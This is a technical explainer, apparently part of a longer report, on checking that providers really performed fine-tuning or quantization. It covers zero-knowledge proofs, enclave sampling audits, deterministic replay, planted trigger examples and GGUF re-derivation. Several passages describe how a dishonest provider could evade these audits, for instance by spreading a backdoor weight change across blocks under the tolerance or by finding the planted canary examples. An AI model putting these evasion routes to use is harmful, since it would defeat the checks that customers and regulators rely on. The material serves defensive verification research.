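A provider may be able to forge an attestation by opening its own server, but that doesn't help it forge a zero-knowledge proof. VeriLoRA, the zero-knowledge system for LoRA fine-tuning, works for models with up to 13 billion weights. The main obstacle is time. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

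Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*, presented the system at NDSS, a security conference, following the 2025 preprint. The provider proves one training step at a time. In each step, it:

1. commits to the frozen base weights, the current adapter matrices A and B, and the training example;
2. runs the model on the example (the *forward pass*) and proves every operation;
3. works backwards through the layers (the *backward pass*) to find the *gradient*, which measures how a small change to each number in A and B would change the error, and proves these operations too;
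4. multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, subtracts the result from A and B, and proves the subtraction.

The new A and B are the starting point for the next step.

### Matrix products and sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices. Each entry in the product comes from multiplying a row by a column. Suppose the row is (1, 3, 2, 5) and the column is (4, 2, 5, 3). The provider claims that the entry is

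1 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 35.

The verifier has only commitments to the row and the column. The *sumcheck* protocol lets it test the claim by repeatedly halving the row and the column until each contains a single number.

To halve the row, the provider draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its counterpart in the second half. The line from 1 to 2 is 1 + x, and the line from 3 to 5 is 3 + 2x. At x = 0 these give the first half of the row, and at x = 1 they give the second half. The lines for the column are 4 + x and 2 + x. The provider multiplies the matching lines, adds the results and sends the verifier this formula:

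(1 + x)(4 + x) + (3 + 2x)(2 + x) = 10 + 12x + 3x²

The formula gives 10 at x = 0 and 25 at x = 1, and the verifier confirms that these add up to 35. It then picks a random value, say x = 3, where the formula gives 73. At x = 3 the row is (4, 9) and the column is (7, 5), so the provider must now prove that 4 × 7 + 9 × 5 = 73.

The provider halves the lists again in the same way and sends

(4 + 5y)(7 − 2y) = 28 + 27y − 10y².

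The values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 28 and 45, which add to 73. The verifier picks y = 2, for which the formula gives 42. Each list has shrunk to one number, 14 for the row and 3 for the column. The provider then *opens* its commitments, which means it proves that the committed row and column give 14 and 3 when x = 3 and y = 2. Since 14 × 3 = 42, the verifier accepts.

If the provider had claimed 36 instead, it would have needed a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 36, such as 10 + 13x + 3x². At x = 3 this gives 76, so the provider would have had to prove that 4 × 7 + 9 × 5 = 76, which is also false. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of x. The lie would go undetected only if the verifier picked one of those values, and VeriLoRA's random values come from a set of about 2²⁵⁴ numbers.

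A row of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds. One run of the protocol can cover a whole matrix product, because the verifier first combines all the entries into a random weighted sum. In VeriLoRA the provider calculates each random value by hashing its earlier messages, so nobody has to send the values. The provider also has to fix each formula before it learns the corresponding value.

### Activations, softmax and lookup tables

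Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but a language model also uses functions that these operations can't express exactly. An *activation function* applies a curve to each number separately. *Softmax* uses exponentials to turn a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

For these, Liao, Wang and colleagues use *lookup arguments*. A public table lists every permitted input with its correct output, and the provider proves that each secret pair it used appears in the table. For a small example with single numbers, suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 4, and the secret values are 2, 2 and 4. The provider commits to the number of times it used each entry, which is 0, 2 and 1. The verifier then picks a random number, say 1, and adds it to every value. The check is whether

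1/(2+1) + 1/(2+1) + 1/(4+1) = 0/(1+1) + 2/(2+1) + 1/(4+1).

If one of the secret values had been 3, the left side would contain 1/4, and the counts could make the two sides equal only for a few choices of the random number. To check input-output pairs, the provider uses another random number to combine each pair into a single value.

VeriLoRA's tables have 65,536 rows each. An input outside the range a table covers has to be scaled down, and the provider proves separately that the remainder is within bounds. Softmax needs an even larger range, so VeriLoRA splits the exponent into digits. For example, e⁻³⁷ = e⁻³⁰ × e⁻⁷, so two tables of ten rows can replace one of a hundred. VeriLoRA uses five digits with 65,536 possible values each. The five tables have 327,680 rows in total and replace a single table of 2⁸⁰ rows, which would be too large to store.

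The backward pass uses the same methods, with an extra table for the slope of the activation function.

The preprint's equations appear to have two gaps. The formula for the gradient leaves out the *residual connection*, the path by which each layer adds its input directly to its output. And the conditions for softmax don't require the weights in each row to add up to 1, so a provider could apparently scale them all up or down. The released code may handle both correctly, but a verifier would have to check, because a proof shows only that the equations encoded in it hold.

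### How long a whole job would take

Liao and colleagues measured a single step with one training example on one NVIDIA A100. Proving the step took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and up to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Producing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds.

In the PAL\*M tests, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model on about 51,800 records took less than five hours. Proving 51,800 steps at 122 seconds each would take about 73 days, not counting commitments. The frozen weights need only one commitment for the whole job, but Liao and colleagues describe the commitment time as covering intermediate values, which change at every step. If the provider had to spend another 156 seconds on commitments at every step, the total would be about 167 days.

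This comparison is rough. The proving time is for a smaller model on an older GPU. VeriLoRA puts adapters on only one of the four matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, the part that combines information from different tokens. It also uses the simplest update rule, while most fine-tuning uses AdamW, which is more complicated. And fine-tuning programs often process several records per update, so a real job might have far fewer steps, each with more to prove.

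The preprint also doesn't state how many tokens the training example had, which matters a great deal. Xia and colleagues, who include one of VeriLoRA's designers, ran the released code on examples of different lengths. They report the last total in the table, and the others are calculated from their percentages.

| Weights | Tokens in the example | Proving time per step | Opening the frozen weights | Opening intermediate values |
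|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 38 s | 11.5 s | 6.2 s |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 253 s | 11.5 s | 54.6 s |
| 13 billion | 64 | 45 s | 12.4 s | 6.7 s |
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 327 s | 12.4 s | 67.7 s |

For the 7-billion-weight model, 51,800 steps would therefore take about 23 days with very short records and 152 days with long ones. Putting several short records into one step should reduce the time, because the provider would open the frozen weights less often.

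The provider can also prove different training steps on different machines, because once training is over it knows the adapter matrices at every step. A hundred A100s could reduce the 73 days to about 18 hours, although the total GPU time would be the same.

Checking the proofs would also be slow. At 1.9 seconds each, VeriLoRA's best figure, checking 51,800 proofs would take 27 hours, several times as long as the training. Xia and colleagues found checking even slower, at 14–31% of the proving time, or at least 45 seconds for the 327-second proof.

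### One proof for the whole job

A provider can *fold* thousands of proofs into one instead of sending them all. It checks the proofs for two training steps and produces a new proof that it checked them correctly. It then combines the new proofs in pairs until one remains. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, by Akgül, Borg and colleagues, builds its design around this idea. The design also covers AdamW and chains the hashes of successive adapters so that a provider can't skip a step.

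The paper's figures look much better than VeriLoRA's. Proving a step with examples of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds for an adapter of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, on a server with two to four GPUs. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes and took 0.18 seconds to check.

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Akgül and colleagues mention containers and scripts for reproducing their results, but in their account of the experiments they don't link to any code or name the base model or the proof software. They give the batch size as 64, so a step with 64 examples of 2,048 tokens would have taken 16.8 seconds to prove. VeriLoRA's code needs about 253 seconds for one such example with a 7-billion-weight model, which is nearly a thousand times slower per token. A very small base model could account for some of the difference. The paper also reports 10,000 steps per pass, but one pass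 over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125. The design is useful, but VeriLoRA's figures are a much safer basis for estimates because other people can run its code.

### Was it the agreed dataset?

VeriLoRA's commitments fix the training example used in each step, but the preprint describes nothing that connects these examples to an agreed dataset. A provider could train on invented patient records instead of the hospital's and still produce a valid proof.

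Akgül and colleagues close this gap with a hash tree. The provider publishes the tree's top hash before training and then proves that every record it uses belongs to the tree. In one version, a public random seed determines which records go into each batch, so the verifier can work out the order itself. In the other, the provider keeps the order secret and proves membership in zero knowledge, which added about 6% to the reported proving time.

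The public version is risky for medical data because the provider reveals the hashes along the path from each record to the top of the tree, including a plain hash of the record itself. Someone could guess a record's contents and check the guess against that hash, unless the provider adds a secret random value to the record before hashing it.

Proving membership doesn't show that the provider used all of the hospital's records, since it could train on the same hundred over and over. Akgül and colleagues' quotas, such as at most 5% medical examples per pass, don't show this either, because they only set upper limits. The public seed does show it if the agreed sampling rule goes through the whole dataset. The secret version would also have to prove that each record appears exactly once per pass.

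The ethics board also has to sign the same hash that the proof uses. Ordinary hash functions require many equations inside a proof, so these systems use special ones that require fewer. The easiest solution is for the board to build the special hash tree and sign its top hash. If the board has already signed an ordinary hash, the provider needs a binding proof, as in PAL\*M, to show that both hashes come from the same data.

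### Whole numbers instead of floating point

GPUs train models with *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of almost every operation is rounded. Because of this rounding, a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which varies between GPU programs. Proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a large prime, so they represent weights in *fixed point*, as whole-number multiples of a small unit.

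Akgül and colleagues round numbers to multiples of 1/16,384 by default. A weight of 0.137 becomes 2,245 of these units, or about 0.13702, so the error is small. Training is harder because it changes weights by very small amounts. If the learning rate is 0.0002 and a weight's gradient is 0.05, VeriLoRA's simple rule would change the weight by 0.00001. That is about a sixth of a unit and rounds to zero, so updates this small would never change the weight. Squared gradients, which AdamW needs, can be even smaller. For larger models, Akgül and colleagues advise a finer unit of about one millionth.

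They also accept a new weight if it is within a tolerance of the exact result, which could undermine the proof. The tolerance formula includes the permitted softmax error, 0.003 by default. With a learning rate of 0.0002, AdamW typically moves a weight by about 0.0002 per step. If this reading of the formula is right, a dishonest provider could move every weight about fifteen times that far in any direction and still pass.

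Exact arithmetic avoids the need for a tolerance but can make the model less accurate. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted three language models to whole-number arithmetic to prove their answers. After conversion, Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 8.3%. The other two models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests.

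In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) consider fixed-point arithmetic acceptable for proving answers but not training, because the proof describes a different computation from the one the GPUs ran. How much this matters depends on the claim. A hospital that receives the fixed-point adapter has a proof about the model it will use. But if the provider trained normally, repeated the job in fixed point for the proof and delivered the original adapter, the proof would be about a different model. Fixed-point proofs are also of little use to a regulator who wants to know what happened on a particular group of GPUs last year.

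Theorists are trying to adapt the proofs to rounded arithmetic instead. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) studies this problem and cites Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues' version of sumcheck for approximate computations.

### When every weight changes

Full fine-tuning is much harder to prove than LoRA. The provider has to calculate a full-size gradient for every weight matrix and prove that it did so correctly. It also has to commit to a new set of weights after every update, whereas with LoRA most of the weights never change.

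Existing measurements suggest how long the commitments alone would take. VeriLoRA took 232 seconds to produce its commitments for a 7-billion-weight model. *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues, reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or 14 to 17 minutes for a model of that size. At these speeds, committing to 51,800 updates, one per record, would take between 139 and about 600 days. With 64 records per update, it would take two to nine days. Using AdamW would add to these times because it keeps two running averages for every weight, and the provider would have to commit to those too.

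Researchers have proved full training only for much smaller models. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds per update for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. They consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques.

### Cheaper proofs of other claims

Several systems with similar names prove something easier. ZKLoRA, which Roy and others published in 2025, lets a customer check whether a secret adapter works with a base model before paying for it. It doesn't cover the training, so the owner could have produced the adapter in any way.

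*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a provider can prove that the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base is small, affects few weights or has a low rank, without revealing the difference. For a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned with LoRA, the proof took about 6.2 minutes to generate on one processor core and was 1.7 megabytes. An analysis confirmed that the change to each adapted layer had a rank of exactly 8. The proving time doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Such a proof rules out a secret swap to a completely different model, but not a backdoor, because a harmful change can also have a low rank.

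zkLLMPoT proves a test result, and the order of events gives it much of its value. The provider commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test text, so it can't train the model on the test. For a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues put the proving time at 131 seconds. They reached this figure by adding up separate timings and estimates for individual operations on artificial data, so a complete proof might take longer. A hospital that cares mainly about results could ask for such a proof on patient records that it had kept back, although the provider would then see those records.

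### Prospects for faster proofs

Proofs of single answers have recently become much faster. Solberg used Sable to prove the processing of 4,096 tokens by a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which is 41 to 50 times as long as the same whole-number computation takes without a proof. If a proof of LoRA training took 50 times as long as the training, the PAL\*M job would need about nine days on one GPU instead of several months. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and it doesn't prove a backward pass.

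Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only some of the steps in training a large model from scratch. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, and devices on the network would record what the machines send one another. An auditor would then pick steps at random, and the trainer would prove those steps using software that can handle the GPUs' own floating-point formats. The researchers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. They contrast this with an earlier estimate that proving a large training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list thirteen problems that still need to be solved.

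## Can a customer check a fine-tuning job by sampling parts of it?

A zero-knowledge proof covers every training step, so proving a whole fine-tuning job could take months. A customer satisfied with a good chance of catching a cheat can check a random part of the job instead. AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues presented in March 2026, recomputes parts of an ordinary GPU training run inside an enclave. The customer chooses the parts, and the enclave is on the provider's premises, so the weights never leave.

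### How AFTUNE divides up a job

AFTUNE treats the job as a grid of model layers by training steps, and cuts the grid into blocks of, say, four layers by eight steps. To repeat the work in one block, a checker needs only the numbers at the block's edges: the weights of the four layers before and after the eight steps, and the values those layers exchange with their neighbours in each step.

An audit runs as follows:

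1. Before any contract, the provider publishes the hash of its base model. The customer hashes the training data.
2. During training, the provider stores the numbers at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. After training, the customer picks some blocks.
4. The enclave loads each chosen block, checks the stored numbers against the hashes, and repeats the eight steps for those four layers.
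5. The enclave tells the customer whether the results match.

The provider computes the hashes itself, but it can't choose them freely, because neighbouring blocks share an edge and therefore a hash. Suppose the provider skips steps 9 to 16 and resubmits the step 8 weights as the step 16 weights. The blocks before and after the gap will pass, but any block that covers steps 9 to 16 will fail, because eight steps of training would have changed the weights. The chain starts from the published base model and the customer's own data, so any cheating has to occur inside the grid.

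If nobody checks the bad block, however, the lie survives. Later blocks take its output as their starting point, and they pass.

The enclave never has to hold the whole model, so an ordinary processor with 16 gigabytes of protected memory was enough for the tests. But an owner who can forge attestations, as described earlier, can also forge a passing result.

### The odds of catching a cheat

The customer has to keep its choice of blocks secret until it has received all the hashes. Otherwise the provider could run those blocks honestly and cheat on the rest.

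If a job has N blocks, k of them are bad, and the customer checks s at random, the chance of finding at least one bad block is

P = 1 − (1 − k/N) × (1 − k/(N−1)) × … × (1 − k/(N−s+1)).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 blocks are bad and the customer checks ten at random. The first is good with probability 900/1,000, the second is then good with probability 899/999, and so on. All ten are good about 35% of the time, so the customer has about a 65% chance of catching the provider. If only one block is bad, the chance falls to 10/1,000, or 1%.

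Sampling therefore works well against a provider that wants to save money, because the provider has to skip a lot of work to save much. If it skips a quarter of the steps, checking 16 blocks catches it about 99% of the time, however long the job is. But sampling is bad at catching a provider that tampers with the model only once.

Jin and colleagues used the formula to calculate detection rates for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples, with blocks of four layers by eight steps.

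| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10%, all where data enter the model | 97.8% |
| Swaps in another model at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Alters 20% of the weights at one step | 30% | 51.4% |
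| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

The fourth row's result is less impressive than it looks. Judging from the percentages, the job has about 136 blocks, 16 of which contain the layers where data enter, so checking "10%" seems to mean checking about 14 of those 16. The strategy is still sensible, because a customer who mainly fears poisoned data can check every block where data enter and ignore the others.

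In the hardest case, shown in the last row, the altered weights fit into a single block, so the chance of finding them equals the share of blocks the customer checks.

A private random choice also convinces only the customer who made it. A regulator who reads the result a year later can't tell whether the customer and the provider agreed on the blocks in advance. *ReplayAudit* describes a remedy in which the auditor derives the choice from the provider's hashes and a random number that a public service releases after the provider has submitted the hashes. Anyone can then recompute the choice. The main prototype still uses the auditor's own random numbers.

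### What the audit costs

Most of the extra training time goes into computing hashes, which makes the GPU wait. Larger blocks have fewer edges, so they need less hashing and storage, but each one takes longer to check. Jin and colleagues measured this overhead for full fine-tuning on 2,048 examples.

| Model | Block (layers × steps) | Added training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
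| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

These runs used the simplest update rule. With AdamW, the middle configuration for Llama added 33% to the training time and needed 207 gigabytes. To save storage, the provider kept only every eighth set of weights and recomputed the others when the customer asked for them. Recomputing took up to 15 seconds per block for Llama with the simplest update rule.

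LoRA reduces the overhead to 16–17% for Llama, because the provider no longer has to hash large sets of changing weights. It reduces storage much less, to about 115 gigabytes, because the values that pass between layers take up most of the space. For a LoRA job with 51,800 records, like those in the PAL\*M tests, storage would be about 2.9 terabytes. The provider would have to keep all of it until the last audit, which is inconvenient if a regulator might audit the job a year later.

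Checking a LoRA block took 34 seconds. The 51,800-record job would have about 3,400 blocks, so the customer could check 16 of them in about nine minutes, or all of them in about 33 hours on one processor. This rough estimate leaves out the time to prepare the blocks, but it suggests that even a complete check would be far faster than a zero-knowledge proof.

### Rounding errors and the tolerance

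The enclave and the GPU add numbers in different orders, so floating-point rounding gives them slightly different results. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. If a chip adds the last two first, the sum is −65,503, which the 16-bit format can't represent, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0.

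AFTUNE therefore accepts a block if the results are close enough:

‖recomputed − recorded‖ ÷ ‖recorded‖ ≤ τ

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the provider recorded (3, 4) and the enclave gets (3.001, 4), the error is 0.001 ÷ 5 = 0.0002. The customer has to set the tolerance τ high enough to allow for rounding errors in an honest run, and a dishonest provider can try to hide changes that keep the error below τ.

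To test how much a provider could hide, Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest weight change that would plant a backdoor or make the model give a wrong answer to one chosen input. Even with 16-bit numbers, these changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in training. They also tried two published backdoor attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and both produced obvious deviations in the altered blocks. They conclude that 16-bit precision is enough for checking training, although they require 32 bits for checking a model's answers.

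Their tests consider a change that the provider makes all at once, but the tolerance applies separately to each block. The 51,800-record job has about 400 successive blocks for each group of layers. If a backdoor needs a change 100 times as large as the tolerance, a provider could push the weights slightly in the same direction in each of 100 blocks, and every block would pass even if the customer checked them all. The defence works only if this margin is larger than the number of successive blocks, or if the customer also looks for errors that are consistently in the same direction.

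An older scheme, *proof-of-learning*, shows why such gaps matter. Jia and others proposed it in 2021 to prove that someone had done the work of training a model. The trainer saved the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. A verifier repeated some of the steps and accepted results within a tolerance. To save time, it checked only the largest changes to the weights, on the assumption that a forged record would contain suspicious jumps. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the scheme's inventors, showed that a cheat could exploit the tolerance and the predictable choice of checks to forge a record with far less computation than training requires. They concluded that nobody could make the scheme provably secure without a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical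 AI Governance* (2024) still lists a robust version as an unsolved problem.

AFTUNE keeps the tolerance, but it chooses which parts to check at random, so the choice is no longer predictable. It also requires the job to start from a base model whose hash the provider published earlier, which makes inventing a history for an existing model harder.

### Getting exactly the same result

If the recomputation matched the original bit for bit, the customer could reject any difference. ReplayAudit takes this approach. The provider sets its GPU software to perform every operation in a fixed order, and the auditor repeats the sampled steps on the same type of GPU with the same software. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. For the 7-billion-weight model, the fixed order and the record-keeping made training 13% slower with 512-token examples and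 50% slower with 2,048-token ones.

In one trial, the researchers planted three faults in a 100-step job and drew ten steps at random for the auditor to check. The auditor accepted seven and rejected the eighth, because the provider had reported that the weights didn't change when they did. The auditor had to repeat 34 steps to check those eight, because it could start only from saved checkpoints, which were five steps apart.

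ReplayAudit also checks suspicious steps more often, while still checking some of the others at random. It ranks steps by the changes in error and weights that the provider reports. This worked when some steps used four times the agreed learning rate. With five such steps in a 100-step job, ReplayAudit needed 12 checks for a 90% chance of picking a bad one, while plain random sampling needed 37, and the audit took about half as long. But skipped updates didn't stand out, and for those the audit took 38% longer. The provider also writes the reports and could smooth them. Plain random sampling therefore seems the safer default unless the customer suspects a particular kind of cheating.

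Exact matching could also help AFTUNE. The enclave could run on a protected GPU of the type used for training, although Jin and colleagues didn't test this. Or an ordinary processor could reproduce the GPU's arithmetic. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and add numbers when they multiply matrices, and wrote software that does the same on a processor. Its results matched the GPUs' in all 100,000 random tests on small matrices. The software doesn't yet cover the other operations in a model, so it can't repeat a whole training step.

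*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get identical results on different types of GPU. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each operation, which removes most of the differences. Results can still differ when a value lies almost exactly between two rounded ones. If the trainer's GPU gets 2.3449999 and the auditor's gets 2.3450001, rounding to two decimals gives 2.34 and 2.35. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor uses that record to round down too.

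The auditor shouldn't copy every rounding decision, though. If the trainer gets 2.3400001 and rounds down to 2.34, an auditor who gets 2.3399999 and also rounds down ends up with 2.33. So the trainer records its decision only for values close to the halfway point. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier and for GPT-2. The auditor has to repeat the whole job, and the records are large, at about 18 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025, *Verde*).

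*TAO* (2025) keeps the tolerance but sets it separately for each type of operation, which makes cheating harder to hide. Providers can keep using their normal, fast software.

### Two providers and a referee

Verde lets a customer with little computing power settle a dispute between providers. The customer gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they all agree. If the results differ, a referee, who may be the customer, finds the first point where the runs diverged.

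Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each provider saved 20 checkpoints. The referee compares the two lists of hashes and finds the first interval, of 400 steps, in which they differ. The providers rerun those 400 steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. They then rerun those 20 steps, saving a checkpoint after each one, to find the first step that differs. Within that step, the referee compares hashes for each operation and recomputes only the first one that differs. In total, the providers rerun just over 5% of the job.

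The customer gets the right result as long as at least one provider is honest, but can't detect cheating if all of them cheat in the same way. The method also needs software that gives the same answer on different GPUs. Arun and colleagues wrote such a library, and it made LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model take 2.26 times as long. With two providers, the job would therefore need about 4.5 times the usual computation.

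Several of the same researchers later applied the idea to a complete training run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any single step on an ordinary computer, including a Mac, and get exactly the published result. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take too long, so they invite many people to check different steps. People can do these checks because the researchers published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

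For a confidential model, the important difference between these methods is who gets to see the weights.

| Method | Who repeats the work | Who sees the weights | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE | An enclave, for sampled blocks | Only the provider | No |
| Proof-of-learning | The verifier, for the largest updates | The verifier | No |
| ReplayAudit | The auditor, for sampled steps | The auditor | Yes, on matching GPUs |
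| Recorded rounding | An auditor, for the whole job | The auditor | Yes, on three types of GPU |
| Verde | At least one other provider, for the whole job | Every provider, and the referee has the starting weights | Yes |

Only AFTUNE suits a provider with a secret base model. The others are more useful to a customer who rents computers to fine-tune a public model and doesn't mind the auditor seeing the data.

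### Planting test examples in the data

All these methods need the provider's cooperation, but *vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, proposes a test that a customer can run without it. The customer adds a few examples to the training data, typically 0.5% of the total. Each has a question that ends with the same unusual phrase, the *trigger*, and an answer that begins with another, the *signature*. After training, the customer sends the model about ten questions that contain the trigger. A model that learned from the data should begin its answers with the signature, and any other model almost certainly won't. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of guessing the signature at less than one in 10³².

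They tried the test on three open models and seven datasets. In most cases, more than 90% of the planted questions produced the signature. The lowest rate was 36%, for Llama 2 with Japanese news summaries. That still passed because the test required only 10%. The planted examples had little effect on how well the models did their normal tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service with two models and 1,500 examples per job, and every planted question produced the signature.

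Zhang and colleagues conclude that OpenAI performs the fine-tuning as stated, but their test only rules out a provider that returns the base model unchanged or trains on something else. It can't show that OpenAI made the three passes over the data that they ordered, since one pass was often enough for a model to learn the signature. It also can't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning, as they acknowledge, or reveal poisoned examples that the provider added.

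The test is also weak against a provider that uses only some of the data. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a customer plants 50 examples among 10,000 and requires half of the signatures to appear, the provider must train on about half of the data to have an even chance of passing. But all the planted examples share one trigger and one signature, and in another of the group's experiments, a model learned the pattern from just five examples. A random tenth of the data has about a 57% chance of containing at least five of the 50. If it does, a provider that trains on only that tenth would probably pass, whatever share of signatures the customer requires.

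A provider could also look for the planted examples and train only on those. GPT-4o found them in one of 11 attempts, when they made up a tenth of a very small dataset. Searching for repeated phrases worked better. In two of five datasets, a search for the most common ten-word phrases found part of the signature within the first 0.5% of the data. Zhang and colleagues consider this attack unreliable because the provider doesn't know how long the signature is. That seems optimistic, since a provider can easily try several lengths. Customers could make the search harder by using many different signatures, but the model would then need several examples of each.

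*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) uses invisible characters as marks instead of phrases, so the visible text stays the same. The method is mainly for authors who want to find out whether someone used their writing. The author picks one mark at random from a set, puts it in the documents, and keeps the others for comparison. If the model reproduces the chosen mark more often than the unused ones, it probably trained on the documents. The test detected 96.7% of the marked collections with no false alarms, in one case with only 40 marked documents, or 4% of the training data. The marks survived several standard programs for cleaning text. Li and colleagues assume that the provider won't try to remove the marks, but a provider that knows about them can delete all invisible characters.

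## Can anyone check that a quantized model came from the model it names?

Repeating a quantization is much easier than repeating a training job because it usually takes minutes and the original model is often public. A user can therefore redo the quantization from its disclosed inputs and compare the result with the published file bit for bit. Liu and Tsai call this *re-derivation*, and they tested how well it works for the quantized models that people run on their own computers.

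### From weights to codes

The files in the study use GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Each block of weights has its own scale, and each weight has a short code. Suppose a block has four weights and each code is a whole number from −8 to 7, which fits into four bits. (Real blocks are larger, and many formats also store a minimum value for each block.) If the scale is 0.1, the quantizer divides a weight of 0.37 by 0.1 and stores the result, 3.7, rounded to 4. When someone runs the model, the software multiplies 4 by 0.1 and gets 0.40, which is off by 0.03.

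The quantizer could also choose a slightly smaller scale:

| Weight | Code | Recovered at scale 0.1 | Error | Recovered at scale 0.095 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.095 | 0.025 |
| 0.21 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.68 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.665 | 0.015 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0018 for the first scale and 0.00135 for the second, so a quantizer that minimises this sum would choose 0.095. Calibration data can reverse this choice. Suppose running the model on some text shows that errors in the third weight matter ten times as much as errors in the others. Counting its squared error ten times gives sums of 0.0027 for the first scale and 0.00495 for the second, so the quantizer would now choose 0.1. llama.cpp stores these importance values in a file called an *importance matrix*.

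### What determines the compressed file

Anyone who wants to reproduce a GGUF file exactly needs five things:

- the original weights;
- the recipe, which sets the format for each of the model's matrices;
- the importance matrix, if the quantizer used one;
- the build environment, meaning the version of llama.cpp, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor;
- the tokenizer, the chat template (the pattern for arranging a conversation into one text) and other descriptive data.

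The developer's signature on the original model covers the weights and perhaps the tokenizer and template, but not the other inputs to quantization. A signature on the quantized file shows only who vouches for it. To check that the file came from the original model, someone has to repeat the quantization, and this works only if everyone who repeats it honestly gets the same bytes.

### What publishers disclose

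Liu and Tsai took their 198 repositories from the 200 most downloaded on Hugging Face, leaving out two without model weights. None recorded the build environment, partly because GGUF has no field for it. Publishers could have described it on their model cards, but only 19 cards gave the version of llama.cpp, and none gave the compiler or the processor type.

The other inputs were easier to find. For 148 of the 198 repositories, the original weights and any importance matrix were public. This count is generous because a fine-tuned model could qualify with its parent model's weights. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain the full-precision weights.

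Even when a record is missing, a verifier can guess the build environment and see whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai tried this with four repositories from a publisher who discloses more than most. They repeated the 4-bit and 8-bit quantization of each model on an x86 processor, the usual type in PCs and servers, and on an Arm processor in an Apple computer. The table shows how many of each model's tensors (its matrices and smaller lists of weights) matched exactly. The last column is for a version of llama.cpp built with a compiler setting explained below.

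| File | Tensors | Card only, x86 | With recipe, x86 | With recipe, Arm | With recipe and setting, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
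| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

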